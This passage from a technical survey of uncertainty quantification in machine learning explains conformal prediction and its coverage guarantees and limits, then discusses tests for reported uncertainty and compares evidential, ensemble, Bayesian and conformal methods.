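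In these cases the noise alone would require intervals only about 0.02 wide, so nearly all of the remaining width is epistemic. The Gaussian process did far better on the Griewank function, which suits its kernel, and far worse on Rosenbrock. On the buckling problem with 40 examples, it was more accurate than TabPFN, but its intervals were much too narrow. With 160 examples, both its accuracy and its intervals were better than TabPFN's. Neither kind of prior was reliably better. The test inputs came from the same range as the training inputs, so the comparison provides little evidence about extrapolation.

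The three conditions still apply when a network is trained to imitate Bayesian inference. Its synthetic training datasets define both the prior and the model, and a real dataset unlike any of them is an unfamiliar input to the network. *Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) also warns that TabPFN's behaviour depends on how well its pretraining prior matches the task.

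### Is an explicit prior an advantage?

A Bayesian can reply that depending on a prior is no special weakness. Data from one region are compatible with many possibilities outside it, so every method that reports anything there relies on assumptions. An ensemble's assumptions come from its architecture, starting weights and training procedure, and an evidential network's come partly from λ. The Bayesian states the assumptions explicitly, so other people can examine them and repeat the calculation with different ones.

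This reply is convincing for the straight line. Anyone who reads "the outcome is a slope times x" can object that the true relationship might be curved, add a cubic term and see the report at x = 10 change from 0.1 to 700. The reply is almost as convincing for a Gaussian process, because a designer can draw curves from the prior before seeing any data and check whether they look plausible.

The reply is weaker for a deep network. The network's prior is an explicit formula for the weights, but few readers would foresee from it that outputs could reach the thousands, or change at random when a pixel at the edge of an image is lit. Drawing functions from the prior reveals such behavior only at inputs that someone thinks to try. An approximation such as dropout then adds restrictions that are not in the stated prior. The program that generates synthetic data for prior-data fitted networks can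 be inspected if its developers publish it, but Nagler and Rügamer point out that the trained network provides neither an explicit prior nor an explicit model.

Even a fully explicit prior doesn't determine how much uncertainty a network should report. Fellaji and colleagues decline to define a numerical score for epistemic uncertainty because the right amount depends on the prior, and many priors are defensible. They test only whether the uncertainty rises or falls when it should.

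## What do conformal guarantees cover, and what do they leave out?

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, replaces a single prediction with a set of outcomes, such as "cat or dog" or "2.7 to 3.3 metres". The set contains the true outcome with a probability that the user chooses, often 90%. Unlike a Bayesian guarantee, this guarantee doesn't depend on a good prior or an accurate model. The method still needs a model to start from, and according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), it works best when that model already predicts well.

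### A guarantee from ranks

The cheapest version, split conformal prediction, holds back some labelled examples from training. For a network that estimates distances, it works like this:

1. Train the network on the rest of the data.
2. Run it on the n held-back examples, called the calibration set, and give each one a score, such as the size of the network's error.
3. Sort the scores. For a 90% target, the threshold is the score with rank 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
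4. For a new input, report every outcome whose score would not exceed the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that is 0.3 metres and the network predicts 3 metres, the interval is 2.7 to 3.3 metres. For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability of the label. With a threshold of 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%, so a photograph that the network rates 67% cat, 25% dog and 8% fox gets the set "cat or dog".

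The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 calibration examples and the new one is equally likely. This is true if the examples are independent draws from the same source. If no scores tie, the new example's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the true outcome exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%.

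*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result that coverage with n examples is never below the target and, if there are no ties, exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). For a 90% target and 99 examples, the limits are 90% and 91%, and coverage is exactly 90% because 0.9 × 100 is a whole number. With 100 examples, coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%.

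The argument doesn't depend on any property of the network. A network that output "3 metres" for every input would also get 90% coverage, but its intervals might have to extend 1.6 metres either side of the prediction instead of 0.3.

The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new inputs. With 99 calibration examples, the coverage on new inputs varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With fewer than nine examples, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so the method has to report every possible outcome.

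### What 90% on average can hide

Suppose 95% of a hospital's scans are of familiar kinds, and the sets contain the right diagnosis for 94.7% of those. Overall coverage is then 90% even if the sets miss the right diagnosis for every other scan. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a doctor's 95% intervals are wrong for every patient under 25 and right more than 95% of the time for older ones.

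Marginal coverage is an average over all inputs. A patient would prefer conditional coverage, where the prediction set has at least a 90% chance of containing the true answer for each input separately.

The choice of score affects how evenly coverage is spread. Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* that when the score is 1 minus the label's probability, coverage can be higher for easy inputs at the expense of difficult ones. A popular alternative, adaptive prediction sets, adds labels from the most probable downwards until their total probability reaches a calibrated threshold. If the network's probabilities were exactly right, this would give 90% coverage at every input. In practice it tends to spread coverage more evenly than other scores, but how evenly depends on the reliability of the network's probabilities, which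 is itself in question.

### Why coverage at every input is out of reach

No choice of score can guarantee conditional coverage for every data distribution and still give useful intervals. Any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input, except those with a positive chance of recurring exactly. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014).

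The reason is the two-worlds argument, applied this time inside the support. If a range of inputs around x is so narrow that only one input in a million falls inside it, a training set of 1,000 examples misses it 99.9% of the time. Suppose a second world differs from the first only inside that range, where every outcome is 50 metres larger. The training data are nearly always the same in both worlds, so the report at x is too, and it has to cover the outcome in both. Since the 50 could have been any number, each conceivable outcome must be in the report about 90% of the time.

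A method can satisfy the definition without using any data, by reporting all outcomes 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise, whatever the input.

Barber and colleagues therefore tried a weaker requirement, such as 90% coverage within every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. A simple way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. At most 0.5% of cases are then misses, so even if they all fall in a group that makes up 5% of cases, they affect only a tenth of it. Barber and colleagues proved that, for continuous inputs, essentially no method can meet the requirement with shorter intervals on average. If the errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread everywhere, the intervals must be 1.7 times as wide as for 90% coverage overall.

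Conformal prediction can give useful guarantees for groups named in advance, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35. If the groups don't overlap, the method calibrates each one separately. If they do, it gives each input the largest threshold of any group that contains it, using a slightly stricter rank to set the thresholds.

How many groups this can handle depends on the VC dimension of the collection, the complexity measure also used in the results on learning to detect unfamiliar inputs. Barber and colleagues prove that the 99.5% route is again the best available if the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n here counts all the labelled examples. (This version requires coverage for all exchangeable data, which is slightly more demanding.) One natural collection is the set of all balls, each containing the inputs within some distance of a centre. In d dimensions, its VC dimension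 is d + 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. For inputs made of that many continuous numbers, up to 1,535 labelled examples would not be enough to improve on the 99.5% route.

Calibrating separately for each group doesn't help with a kind of input that nobody has seen. That group has no calibration examples, so the only valid prediction set is the one that contains every possible outcome.

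*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the average outcome at each input, including Barber's from 2020, which researchers can avoid by using pairs of labels.

### When the inputs change

Exchangeability fails if the network moves to another hospital with different patients. Tibshirani and colleagues correct the method for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. They weight each calibration score by the ratio of the input's density in the new source to its density in the old one.

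Suppose 10% of scans are blurred at the old hospital and 50% at the new one. A blurred scan gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a sharp one gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. If 10 of the 99 calibration scans are blurred, they carry about half of the calibration weight. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total. That total includes the new scan's own weight, which the method places at infinity because the scan's score is unknown. Reweighting makes coverage more variable because it reduces the effective sample size, which for these 99 scans is about 36 by a standard formula.

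Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They ran the experiment 5,000 times with a linear model and a 90% coverage target, resampling the test data unevenly to create a shift.

| Test data | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | None | 90.2% |
| Shifted | None | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True density ratio | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated density ratio | 91.0% |

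To estimate the ratio, they trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires unlabelled inputs from the new source. If the classifier gives an input an 80% chance of being new, that input's weight is proportional to 0.8/0.2.

Near the edge of the support, the new input's own weight can also make the set contain every outcome. The weights of 99 calibration examples total about 99, so if the new input's weight is more than 11, over a tenth of the total lies at infinity and the threshold is infinite. Outside the support, the old density is zero and the ratio is infinite, so the formula always gives the set of all outcomes. The theorem excludes such inputs, but that set would be the right one to report for someone who assumes nothing about them.

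Weighted conformal prediction depends on the ratio between the test and training densities, which can't be estimated from the original training data alone. Estimates of this ratio are also unreliable at the extremes. When Tibshirani and colleagues used a random forest to estimate it, the classifier sometimes assigned a probability of 1 to an input being new, which produced an infinite weight in about 2% of cases. These were false alarms, because the shifted data came from the same measurements as the training data. The researchers removed them by keeping the classifier's probabilities between 1% and 99%, but this also limits how strongly the method can react to an input that really is outside the support of the training data.

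The weights depend only on the inputs, so they cannot correct for a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same strategy to label shift, where the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same.

### Correcting the threshold after each miss

Online conformal methods adjust the threshold as true outcomes arrive. They don't require the density ratio, but each outcome must be available soon after its prediction. For a 90% target, a distance estimator might raise its threshold by 9 centimetres after every miss and lower it by 1 centimetre after every success, so that the changes cancel if one prediction in ten misses.

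If errors never exceed 2 metres, the threshold cannot drift away. Above 2 metres there are no misses, so it can only fall, and below zero every prediction misses, so it can only rise. It therefore stays within a range 2.1 metres wide. After T predictions, its total change in metres is

0.09 × misses − 0.01 × successes = 0.1 × (misses − T/10).

Since this can't exceed 2.1 metres in either direction, the number of misses is always within 21 of T/10. After 1,000 predictions, between 7.9% and 12.1% have missed. This holds for any sequence of inputs and outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses.

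But the method widens its intervals only after some have missed. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 metres when a robot enters a building full of glass doors, where the network's errors are all 1 metre. The first eight intervals miss, because they start as narrow as those for familiar inputs and the threshold takes that long to pass 1 metre. The intervals are then wide for every input, including walls. When the robot leaves the building, the threshold takes about 70 predictions to come down again. Average coverage over time is still correct.

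### Does a large set mean ignorance?

The size of a conformal set, often read as a measure of uncertainty, doesn't reliably show how much a model knows. Suppose Anna has seen 10,000 tosses of a coin and Ben has seen none. Both give heads a probability of 50%, so at a 90% coverage target both report "heads or tails". Anna's set is large only because the outcome is noisy. A set can also be small when the model is ignorant. If an animal classifier gives "cat" a probability of 99% for a photograph of a lorry, its set will usually be just "cat".

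If the score is the size of the error, every interval has the same width, which depends on the total error. Suppose the noise in a distance measurement has a variance of 0.04 and the network's squared error averages 0.01. The scores reflect the sum, 0.05, so a perfect network with a measurement noise variance of 0.05 would produce the same intervals.

Conformalised quantile regression produces prediction intervals whose width varies with the input. The network predicts a low and a high quantile of the outcome, and calibration moves both ends outward or inward by the same amount. The intervals are then wider where the outcome is noisier, but they may not widen where data are scarce. Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues (2026) compared interval lengths on 12 datasets in *CREDO* and found that, in six of them, these intervals were shorter on average for outliers than for typical inputs.

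Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, found that full conformal prediction, which holds no data back, is more closely linked to epistemic uncertainty. For each candidate label, the method retrains or fine-tunes the model with the new input given that label, then checks whether the input's score is consistent with the other scores. Where data are scarce, the model can easily fit any label, so the prediction set can include wrong ones.

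They prove that for a Bayesian learner

variance of a label's probability = current probability × rise after seeing that label.

In the coin example, seeing one head would raise Ben's probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. Multiplying that increase of 1/6 by his initial probability of 1/2 gives 0.083, the variance of his flat distribution. Anna's probability would rise by 0.00005, which gives a variance of 0.000025. The size of the increase therefore distinguishes Ben from Anna, although both of their prediction sets contain both labels.

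Zargarbashi and colleagues found that the difference in size between full and split sets was a poor measure of uncertainty, because a set either includes a label or excludes it. The product of the probability and its rise did much better, and it matched the best existing methods at detecting errors in many tests on images and graphs. An older measure based on the same retraining was better for out-of-distribution images. The identity holds exactly only for Bayesian updating, and retraining for every candidate label takes a lot of computation.

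### Putting epistemic uncertainty into the score

Other researchers keep the split procedure and change the score. EPICSCORE, which Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, divides the calibration set in two. It fits a Bayesian model on the first half to predict the distribution of the original scores from the input. On the second half, it replaces each score with its percentile in that distribution and calibrates the percentiles as usual.

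If the calibrated threshold is the 92nd percentile, the interval at each input extends to the 92nd percentile of the errors the Bayesian model predicts there. That might be 0.3 metres for familiar inputs and 1.1 metres for inputs with few similar training examples. Marginal coverage still holds however bad the model is.

The experiments used 13 datasets, each with 50 random splits, and an interval score that adds the interval's width to a penalty for misses. With original scores from quantile regression, the version that approximates Bayesian inference with dropout was best or statistically tied for best on 12 datasets, by the paper's count. On wave-energy data, it scored 24% lower than ordinary conformalised quantile regression. This is good evidence of better intervals overall, but the test data came from the same source as the training data, and the interval score does not separate the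 model's ignorance from noise in the data.

EPICSCORE also achieves conditional coverage in the limit of unlimited calibration data if the Bayesian model's predicted distribution converges to the true one at every input. No amount of data can ensure this convergence for inputs outside the support of the data distribution. For classifiers, Cabezas and colleagues expect the probabilities of all labels to be low where training data are scarce, which conflicts with Hein and colleagues' proof that ReLU networks can be almost certain far from their training data. Averaging over dropout runs may or may not correct this overconfidence. Cabezas and colleagues leave shifts in the data source to future work.

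CREDO reports separately how much of each prediction interval's width comes from epistemic uncertainty. It samples many settings of a Bayesian network's weights, each of which gives a lower and an upper end for the interval. It then discards the most extreme ends, and the remaining range is called the envelope. Calibration moves both ends of the envelope by the same amount. If the individual intervals average 0.8 metres in width, the envelope is 1.1 metres wide, and calibration adds 0.05 metres at each end, then the final width of 1.2 metres consists of 0.8 for noise, 0.3 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.1 for calibration. An adaptive version discards fewer extremes where the nearest training examples are far from the input.

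The table shows some of the results from 30 random splits of each dataset. Each figure is the average interval length for outliers divided by the average for typical inputs, so a figure above 1 means intervals are longer on average for outliers.

| Dataset | Examples | Conformalised quantile regression | EPICSCORE | CREDO, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 1,030 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
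| Power plant | 9,568 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Electrical grid | 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Medical survey | 15,781 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| House prices | 21,613 | 1.36 | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

CREDO usually widened its intervals most, especially on small datasets, and all its versions reached 90% coverage. But the ratio measures only whether the intervals widen for unusual inputs. Calibration adds one number that depends mostly on typical inputs, so it can't show whether 0.3 metres is the right amount to allow for epistemic uncertainty on a rare input. If the envelope is too wide for typical inputs, calibration can even shrink it everywhere.

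### A guarantee about the probabilities themselves

*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) extends the conformal procedure from sets of outcomes to sets of probability distributions, known as credal sets. Each calibration example needs a whole distribution as its label, such as the share of 100 annotators who chose each answer. The score is the distance between the predicted distribution and that label. With 99 calibration examples, the credal set for a new input contains every distribution whose distance from the prediction is at most the 90th smallest calibration score. By the rank argument, this set contains the true distribution for at least 90% of inputs.

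If the network predicts 67% cat, 25% dog and 8% fox and the threshold is 0.15, the set includes the distribution 55% cat, 35% dog and 10% fox, because its total variation distance from the prediction (half the sum of the absolute differences) is 0.12. The library *probly* includes this version in its benchmark, and the benchmark reserves 20% of the label distributions for calibration.

With this score, the threshold is the same for every input, so it reflects the network's typical error rather than its ignorance about a particular photograph. A second version trains the network to output a Dirichlet distribution, and the set contains the class probabilities that are likely enough under that distribution, so its size can vary between inputs. The usual objection to evidential losses doesn't apply here, because the network is trained on distributions instead of single labels.

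Javanmardi and colleagues tested both versions on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers used 500 pairs for calibration and 500 for testing, and repeated the split ten times. Average coverage matched or exceeded the target.

In simulations that replaced the true distributions with the frequencies of 1, 5, 10 or 100 sampled labels, coverage of the true distribution held up in almost every case, even with one label, but fewer labels gave larger sets. For example, suppose the network correctly predicts a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, and each calibration example has a single toss. Every label is then 0% or 100% heads, so every label is 0.5 away from the prediction. The resulting credal set spans the whole range from 0 to 1, which suggests total ignorance, even though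 the prediction is perfect and the width comes only from sampling noise in the labels.

A credal set can also help in choosing a set of labels. In an example from *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, the probability of label A is between 0.6 and 0.7, that of B between 0.3 and 0.4, and that of C between 0 and 0.1. The set "A or B" then has at least 90% coverage for this input, since C has at most a 10% chance. The method finds the smallest set, on average, that has the required coverage, including some labels at random if necessary. Less ignorance means a narrower credal set, which never leads to a larger set of labels.

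This guarantee doesn't contradict the impossibility of conditional coverage, because it assumes that the credal set contains the true distribution. When nobody can verify that assumption, Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues calibrate on label distributions and get a weaker guarantee that conditional coverage reaches the target with high probability over the data. New inputs must come from the same source as the calibration examples.

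## How can a reported uncertainty be tested, and how do the methods compare?

Anyone with enough held-out labels can check a conformal method's coverage by counting how often its sets contain the true outcome. A stated spread is harder to check because no one observes the true probabilities it refers to. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, each of which checks only some of the three meanings of "faithful": matching the learner's belief, matching the size of its error, and ranking inputs correctly.

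| Test | What the tester does | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | Mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs and compares their uncertainty | Correct ranking by source |
| Rejecting likely errors | Discards the most uncertain inputs and measures accuracy on the rest | Correct ranking by total uncertainty |
| Active learning | Labels the most uncertain inputs and retrains | Correct ranking by how useful a label is |
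| Response to more data | Enlarges the training set and checks that the spread falls | The right direction of change, but not the right size |
| Simulated reference | Retrains on fresh datasets and compares the spreads | The right size for the part of the error that varies between datasets |
| Repeated labels | Compares the stated variance with errors on pairs of labels | The right size of error, on average over a group |
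| Accurate posterior | Compares an approximation with near-exact Bayesian inference | A match to the belief that follows from a given prior |

The first three are the usual tests, and they use only the order of the scores.

### What each test rewards

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) worked out which uncertainty score would do best on each of the usual tests if the true probabilities were known. They compared these tests with one based on regret, which is another name for Lahlou and colleagues' excess error over a perfect predictor. Under the Brier score, regret is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true one.

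Three kinds of hospital scan illustrate how the tests differ. The probabilities are for whether the patient needs a cast.

| Scan | True probability | Prediction | Expected Brier loss | Regret | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Yes |
| Side view | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.09 | Yes |
| New machine | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

The error-rejection test favours a network that rejects the blurred scans, although nobody could predict them better. The regret test favours one that rejects the side views. The detection test favours one that flags scans from the new machine, even if its predictions for them are exactly right. The best detection score is the density of unfamiliar inputs divided by the density of familiar ones, which doesn't depend on the predictions. In active learning, the best input to label is the one that would most reduce the retrained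 network's error over all inputs. If side views are very rare, labelling one helps little, however wrong the network is about them.

Paplhám and colleagues also simulated a problem with a known curve and used the best score for each test to select a fifth of the inputs. The selections for error rejection and regret overlapped by 26% (the inputs in both selections divided by the inputs in either). No other pair overlapped by more than 35%.

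They then ranked 14 methods on images that several people had labelled. The methods included deep ensembles, dropout, a Laplace approximation, Sensoy and colleagues' evidential classifier and the posterior network. The table gives the correlation between the rankings from two tests, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. DCIC is a collection of eight image datasets on subjects such as plankton and trees. Its figures are medians over the five datasets with stable rankings. APPA-REAL contains people's guesses of age from photographs of faces.

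| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, two training runs | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Regret and detection | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Regret and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Detection and active learning | 0.34 | −0.21 | 0.21 |
| Regret and error rejection | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

A method that detects unfamiliar images well may therefore be poor at finding its own reducible errors. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because the regret rankings changed little between training runs. The regret and error-rejection rankings usually agreed because the images with the highest total loss mostly also had the highest regret. On one dataset of tree photographs, where total loss and regret were less closely related, the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25.

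Paplhám and colleagues also used the true regret to choose labels for active learning. On DCIC, this worked about as well as random choice or worse, and on both DCIC and APPA-REAL, choosing by ordinary scores such as the entropy of the prediction generally worked better. Poor performance in active learning is therefore weak evidence that an estimate of the network's current error is inaccurate.

The regret test is also limited because it uses only the order of the scores and measures actual error, which can be zero by luck. If Ben's unseen coin happens to be fair, his forecast of 50% has no regret, although he was right to be unsure. His average squared error matches the variance of his flat distribution, 0.083, only over many coins with biases spread evenly from 0 to 1.

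### Does epistemic calibration test the spread?

Hoarau's proposed criterion, epistemic calibration, compares the stated variance with the average squared distance between predictions drawn from Q and the event's frequency. A model with correct means passes with any spread, so the criterion doesn't test whether the spread is the right size. Hoarau's formal definition requires only that, among inputs that receive the same Q, the event's frequency equals the mean of Q.

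Even an uninformative model can satisfy the criterion. Hoarau's experiments divide CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "cat or not". Each class makes up a tenth of the images, so a model that gave every image a 10% chance of belonging to the class, with any variance, would satisfy the criterion perfectly.

The criterion does detect errors in the mean that ordinary calibration misses, because ordinary calibration groups inputs by their mean prediction alone. For example, a network might predict 0.7 with a narrow spread for half of its inputs and 0.7 with a wide spread for the other half. If the event happens in 90% of the first half and 50% of the second, the overall frequency is 70% and ordinary calibration detects no error. Epistemic calibration separates the halves and finds a squared error of 0.04 in each. Hoarau proves that if a model passes, its spread carries no information about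 the label beyond what the mean provides. The criterion therefore tests whether the spread contains information that the mean should have included.

In practice, few inputs receive exactly the same Q. Hoarau's estimator therefore groups test inputs for which the members of an ensemble, or draws from a posterior, give similar predictions. In each group it does the following:

1. Average each member's predictions over the group.
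2. Find the average squared gap between these averages and the observed frequency.
3. Subtract the average stated variance and take the absolute value.

The estimate is the average over groups, weighted by group size. Hoarau proves that it converges to the true value as the amount of test data and the numbers of members and groups grow.

Coarse groups can produce false errors. Suppose one member predicts 0.4 for one input and 0.6 for another, a second member predicts the reverse, and the event happens half the time for each input. The mean prediction is right for both inputs, but if they fall into one group, each member averages 0.5. The squared gap is then 0 while the stated variance is 0.01, so the estimator gives an error of 0.01.

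On two overlapping clusters of artificial data, most Bayesian and ensemble methods had little error. The exception was the random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, whose error fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to 0.007 with more than 50. On CIFAR-10, dropout and DropConnect, a variant that switches off connections instead of units, did best. Of the methods that provide a suitable variance, the random forest did worst and Bayesian logistic regression second worst.

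Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfect on the artificial clusters, where a straight line is the best boundary between the classes. It did worse on photographs, which fits the definition, because a linear model gets the means wrong there. Hoarau did not test an evidential network, so the ranking doesn't help settle the dispute about evidential losses.

### Which number should summarise the spread?

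Several of these tests also depend on how researchers turn Q into a single number. They usually use mutual information, but Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that it measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance. The table compares mutual information with the variance for four beliefs about a coin.

| Belief about the chance of heads | Mutual information (bits) | Variance |
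|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 (Ben) | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Evenly spread from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.013 |

Someone who holds the second belief knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails. Ben doesn't even know that, yet his mutual information is much lower. Wimmer and colleagues also object that mutual information changes when a belief moves along the scale without changing its width, as in the last two rows. Their example overstates the change, giving 0.08 bits for a belief spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85 when the formula gives 0.043. Using the variance instead fixes the problem with location, but the objection about ignorance remains because the variance is also highest for the second belief.

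They also question adding the two kinds of uncertainty. Total uncertainty about a coin toss cannot exceed 1 bit. They think complete ignorance should count as 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, but that would leave nothing for the aleatoric part, even though the coin might be fair. In their experiments with deep ensembles and Laplace approximations, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell in three of four cases as the training set grew, although the images had not become less ambiguous.

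*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* offers a way to interpret these numbers. Ben's 0.28 bits can serve as an estimate of how far his uncertainty would fall with unlimited tosses, though the actual reduction would be 1 bit if the coin has two heads and 0 if it is fair. It is also the information he expects to gain about the coin's bias from a single toss. For the second belief, the value is 1 bit because a single toss would reveal the bias.

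In simulations with simple models, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that mutual information estimated the gain from one label more accurately than it estimated the long-run fall in uncertainty. This would explain why mutual information is useful in active learning, where the learner chooses only a few labels at a time. They recommend starting from the decision that the prediction will inform. Squared error then gives variance as the measure of uncertainty, and log loss gives entropy. This resolves much of the dispute about location, because log loss penalises a given error in a probability more heavily near 0 or 1. Their approach doesn't provide a pure measure of ignorance, though, and Wimmer and colleagues doubt that ordinary probability distributions can represent ignorance at all.

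### Do the methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 methods on CIFAR-10 and 18 of them on ImageNet. Twelve methods output a spread that the entropy formula can divide into aleatoric and epistemic parts. On ImageNet, the two parts ranked images in a similar order for all twelve, with correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the formula fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

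Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and therefore harder to learn. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary classifier's prediction and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes.

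Paplhám and colleagues reply that a high correlation need not be a failure, because the true quantities may themselves be correlated. Using repeated labels, they measured a correlation of 0.87 between true aleatoric uncertainty and regret on CIFAR-10H. This explains much of the CIFAR-10 result, but the argument is less convincing for ImageNet, which they did not test. The estimate of 0.45 is not decisive either, because it uses the models' own epistemic scores, and noise in those scores would make it too low.

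A better test is whether separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty help with a decision. Paplhám and colleagues prove that anyone who wants to limit both total loss and regret should reject inputs according to a weighted sum of the two true uncertainties. They then looked for the best weighted sum of each method's two estimates. On the two datasets where the true uncertainties clearly differed, this sum came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than the better of the two estimates alone. Current methods therefore gain little from separating the two, even when the true uncertainties differ.

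### Results across the families

A review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, ahead of approximate Bayesian methods in several benchmarks, but adds that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated. Similarly, in the ImageNet benchmark in *probly*, a single ordinary network was hard to beat at error rejection, but deep ensembles and a method that outputs sets of probabilities were clearly better at detecting very different images. Sensoy and colleagues' classifier and the posterior network did worse than the single network at error rejection and were among the worst at detection.

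The results of Mucsányi and colleagues are compatible with this, although the same two evidential methods were best at separating their own correct ImageNet predictions from their wrong ones. These networks were also less accurate, and their advantage disappeared in comparisons at similar accuracy. A system can be good at detecting its mistakes and still make more of them than another system. Accuracy after rejection reflects both how many mistakes a system makes and how well it detects them.

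Rankings also change with the data. Mucsányi and colleagues compared methods on thirteen tasks, and in nine of them the ranking on CIFAR-10 differed substantially from the ranking on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.5 or less. The Mahalanobis score was the best at detecting corrupted ImageNet images, but its developers' procedure uses examples of the unfamiliar inputs, which in this test were images corrupted to the same strength. It lost its lead when the corruption was one level stronger.

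*Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) compares evidential networks with ensembles of five networks at predicting molecular properties. The ensembles made smaller errors on large, smooth datasets, where similar molecules have similar properties. On the smallest dataset, with 272 training molecules, their error was 69% higher than the evidential network's. But the evidential network's 90% intervals contained the true value only 41% to 81% of the time on the smoother datasets. Ranking tests would not have shown that these intervals were too narrow.

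There is less evidence on language models. The *probly* paper covers them in a case study outside its main benchmark, as one of several settings where it describes principled uncertainty methods as largely unexplored. Johnson and colleagues' experiment with the digits of π suggests that a direct test requires questions whose answers the experimenter knows, including some that the model has not learned.

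The four families also differ in which errors they can reflect. An ensemble's spread leaves out the bias that Jiménez and colleagues measured, whereas conformal intervals include it on average because they are based on the network's total error.

| | Evidential | Ensemble | Bayesian | Conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the report describes | A spread that depends mainly on λ, the hand-set target or the course of training | Disagreement caused by whatever the designer varied | The belief that follows from the prior, model and data | A set of outcomes, or of probabilities, sized by errors on held-out data |
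| Guarantee and assumptions | None for the size of the spread under standard losses | None for total error; a bootstrap approaches the Bayesian spread with enough data and a regular, correct model | Stated variance equals expected squared error if the truth comes from the prior and inference is exact | The chosen coverage on average, if calibration and new examples are exchangeable |
| With more data | The best report keeps the same spread for a fixed λ; trained networks vary | Usually narrows, but also depends on network size | Narrows on average with exact inference; approximations can widen | Coverage varies less; sets still reflect noise and remaining error |
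| Outside the support | Depends on how the network extrapolates, on extra training data or on a density model | Depends on architecture, starting weights and training | Depends on the prior and model | No guarantee, unless the set contains every outcome |
| Cost | One network and one forward pass; imitating an ensemble requires training one first | Several training runs and forward passes; five networks cost about five times as much | From a small addition to one network, for simple approximations, to millions of training passes for accurate sampling | Held-out labels and little computation; the full version retrains for every candidate label |
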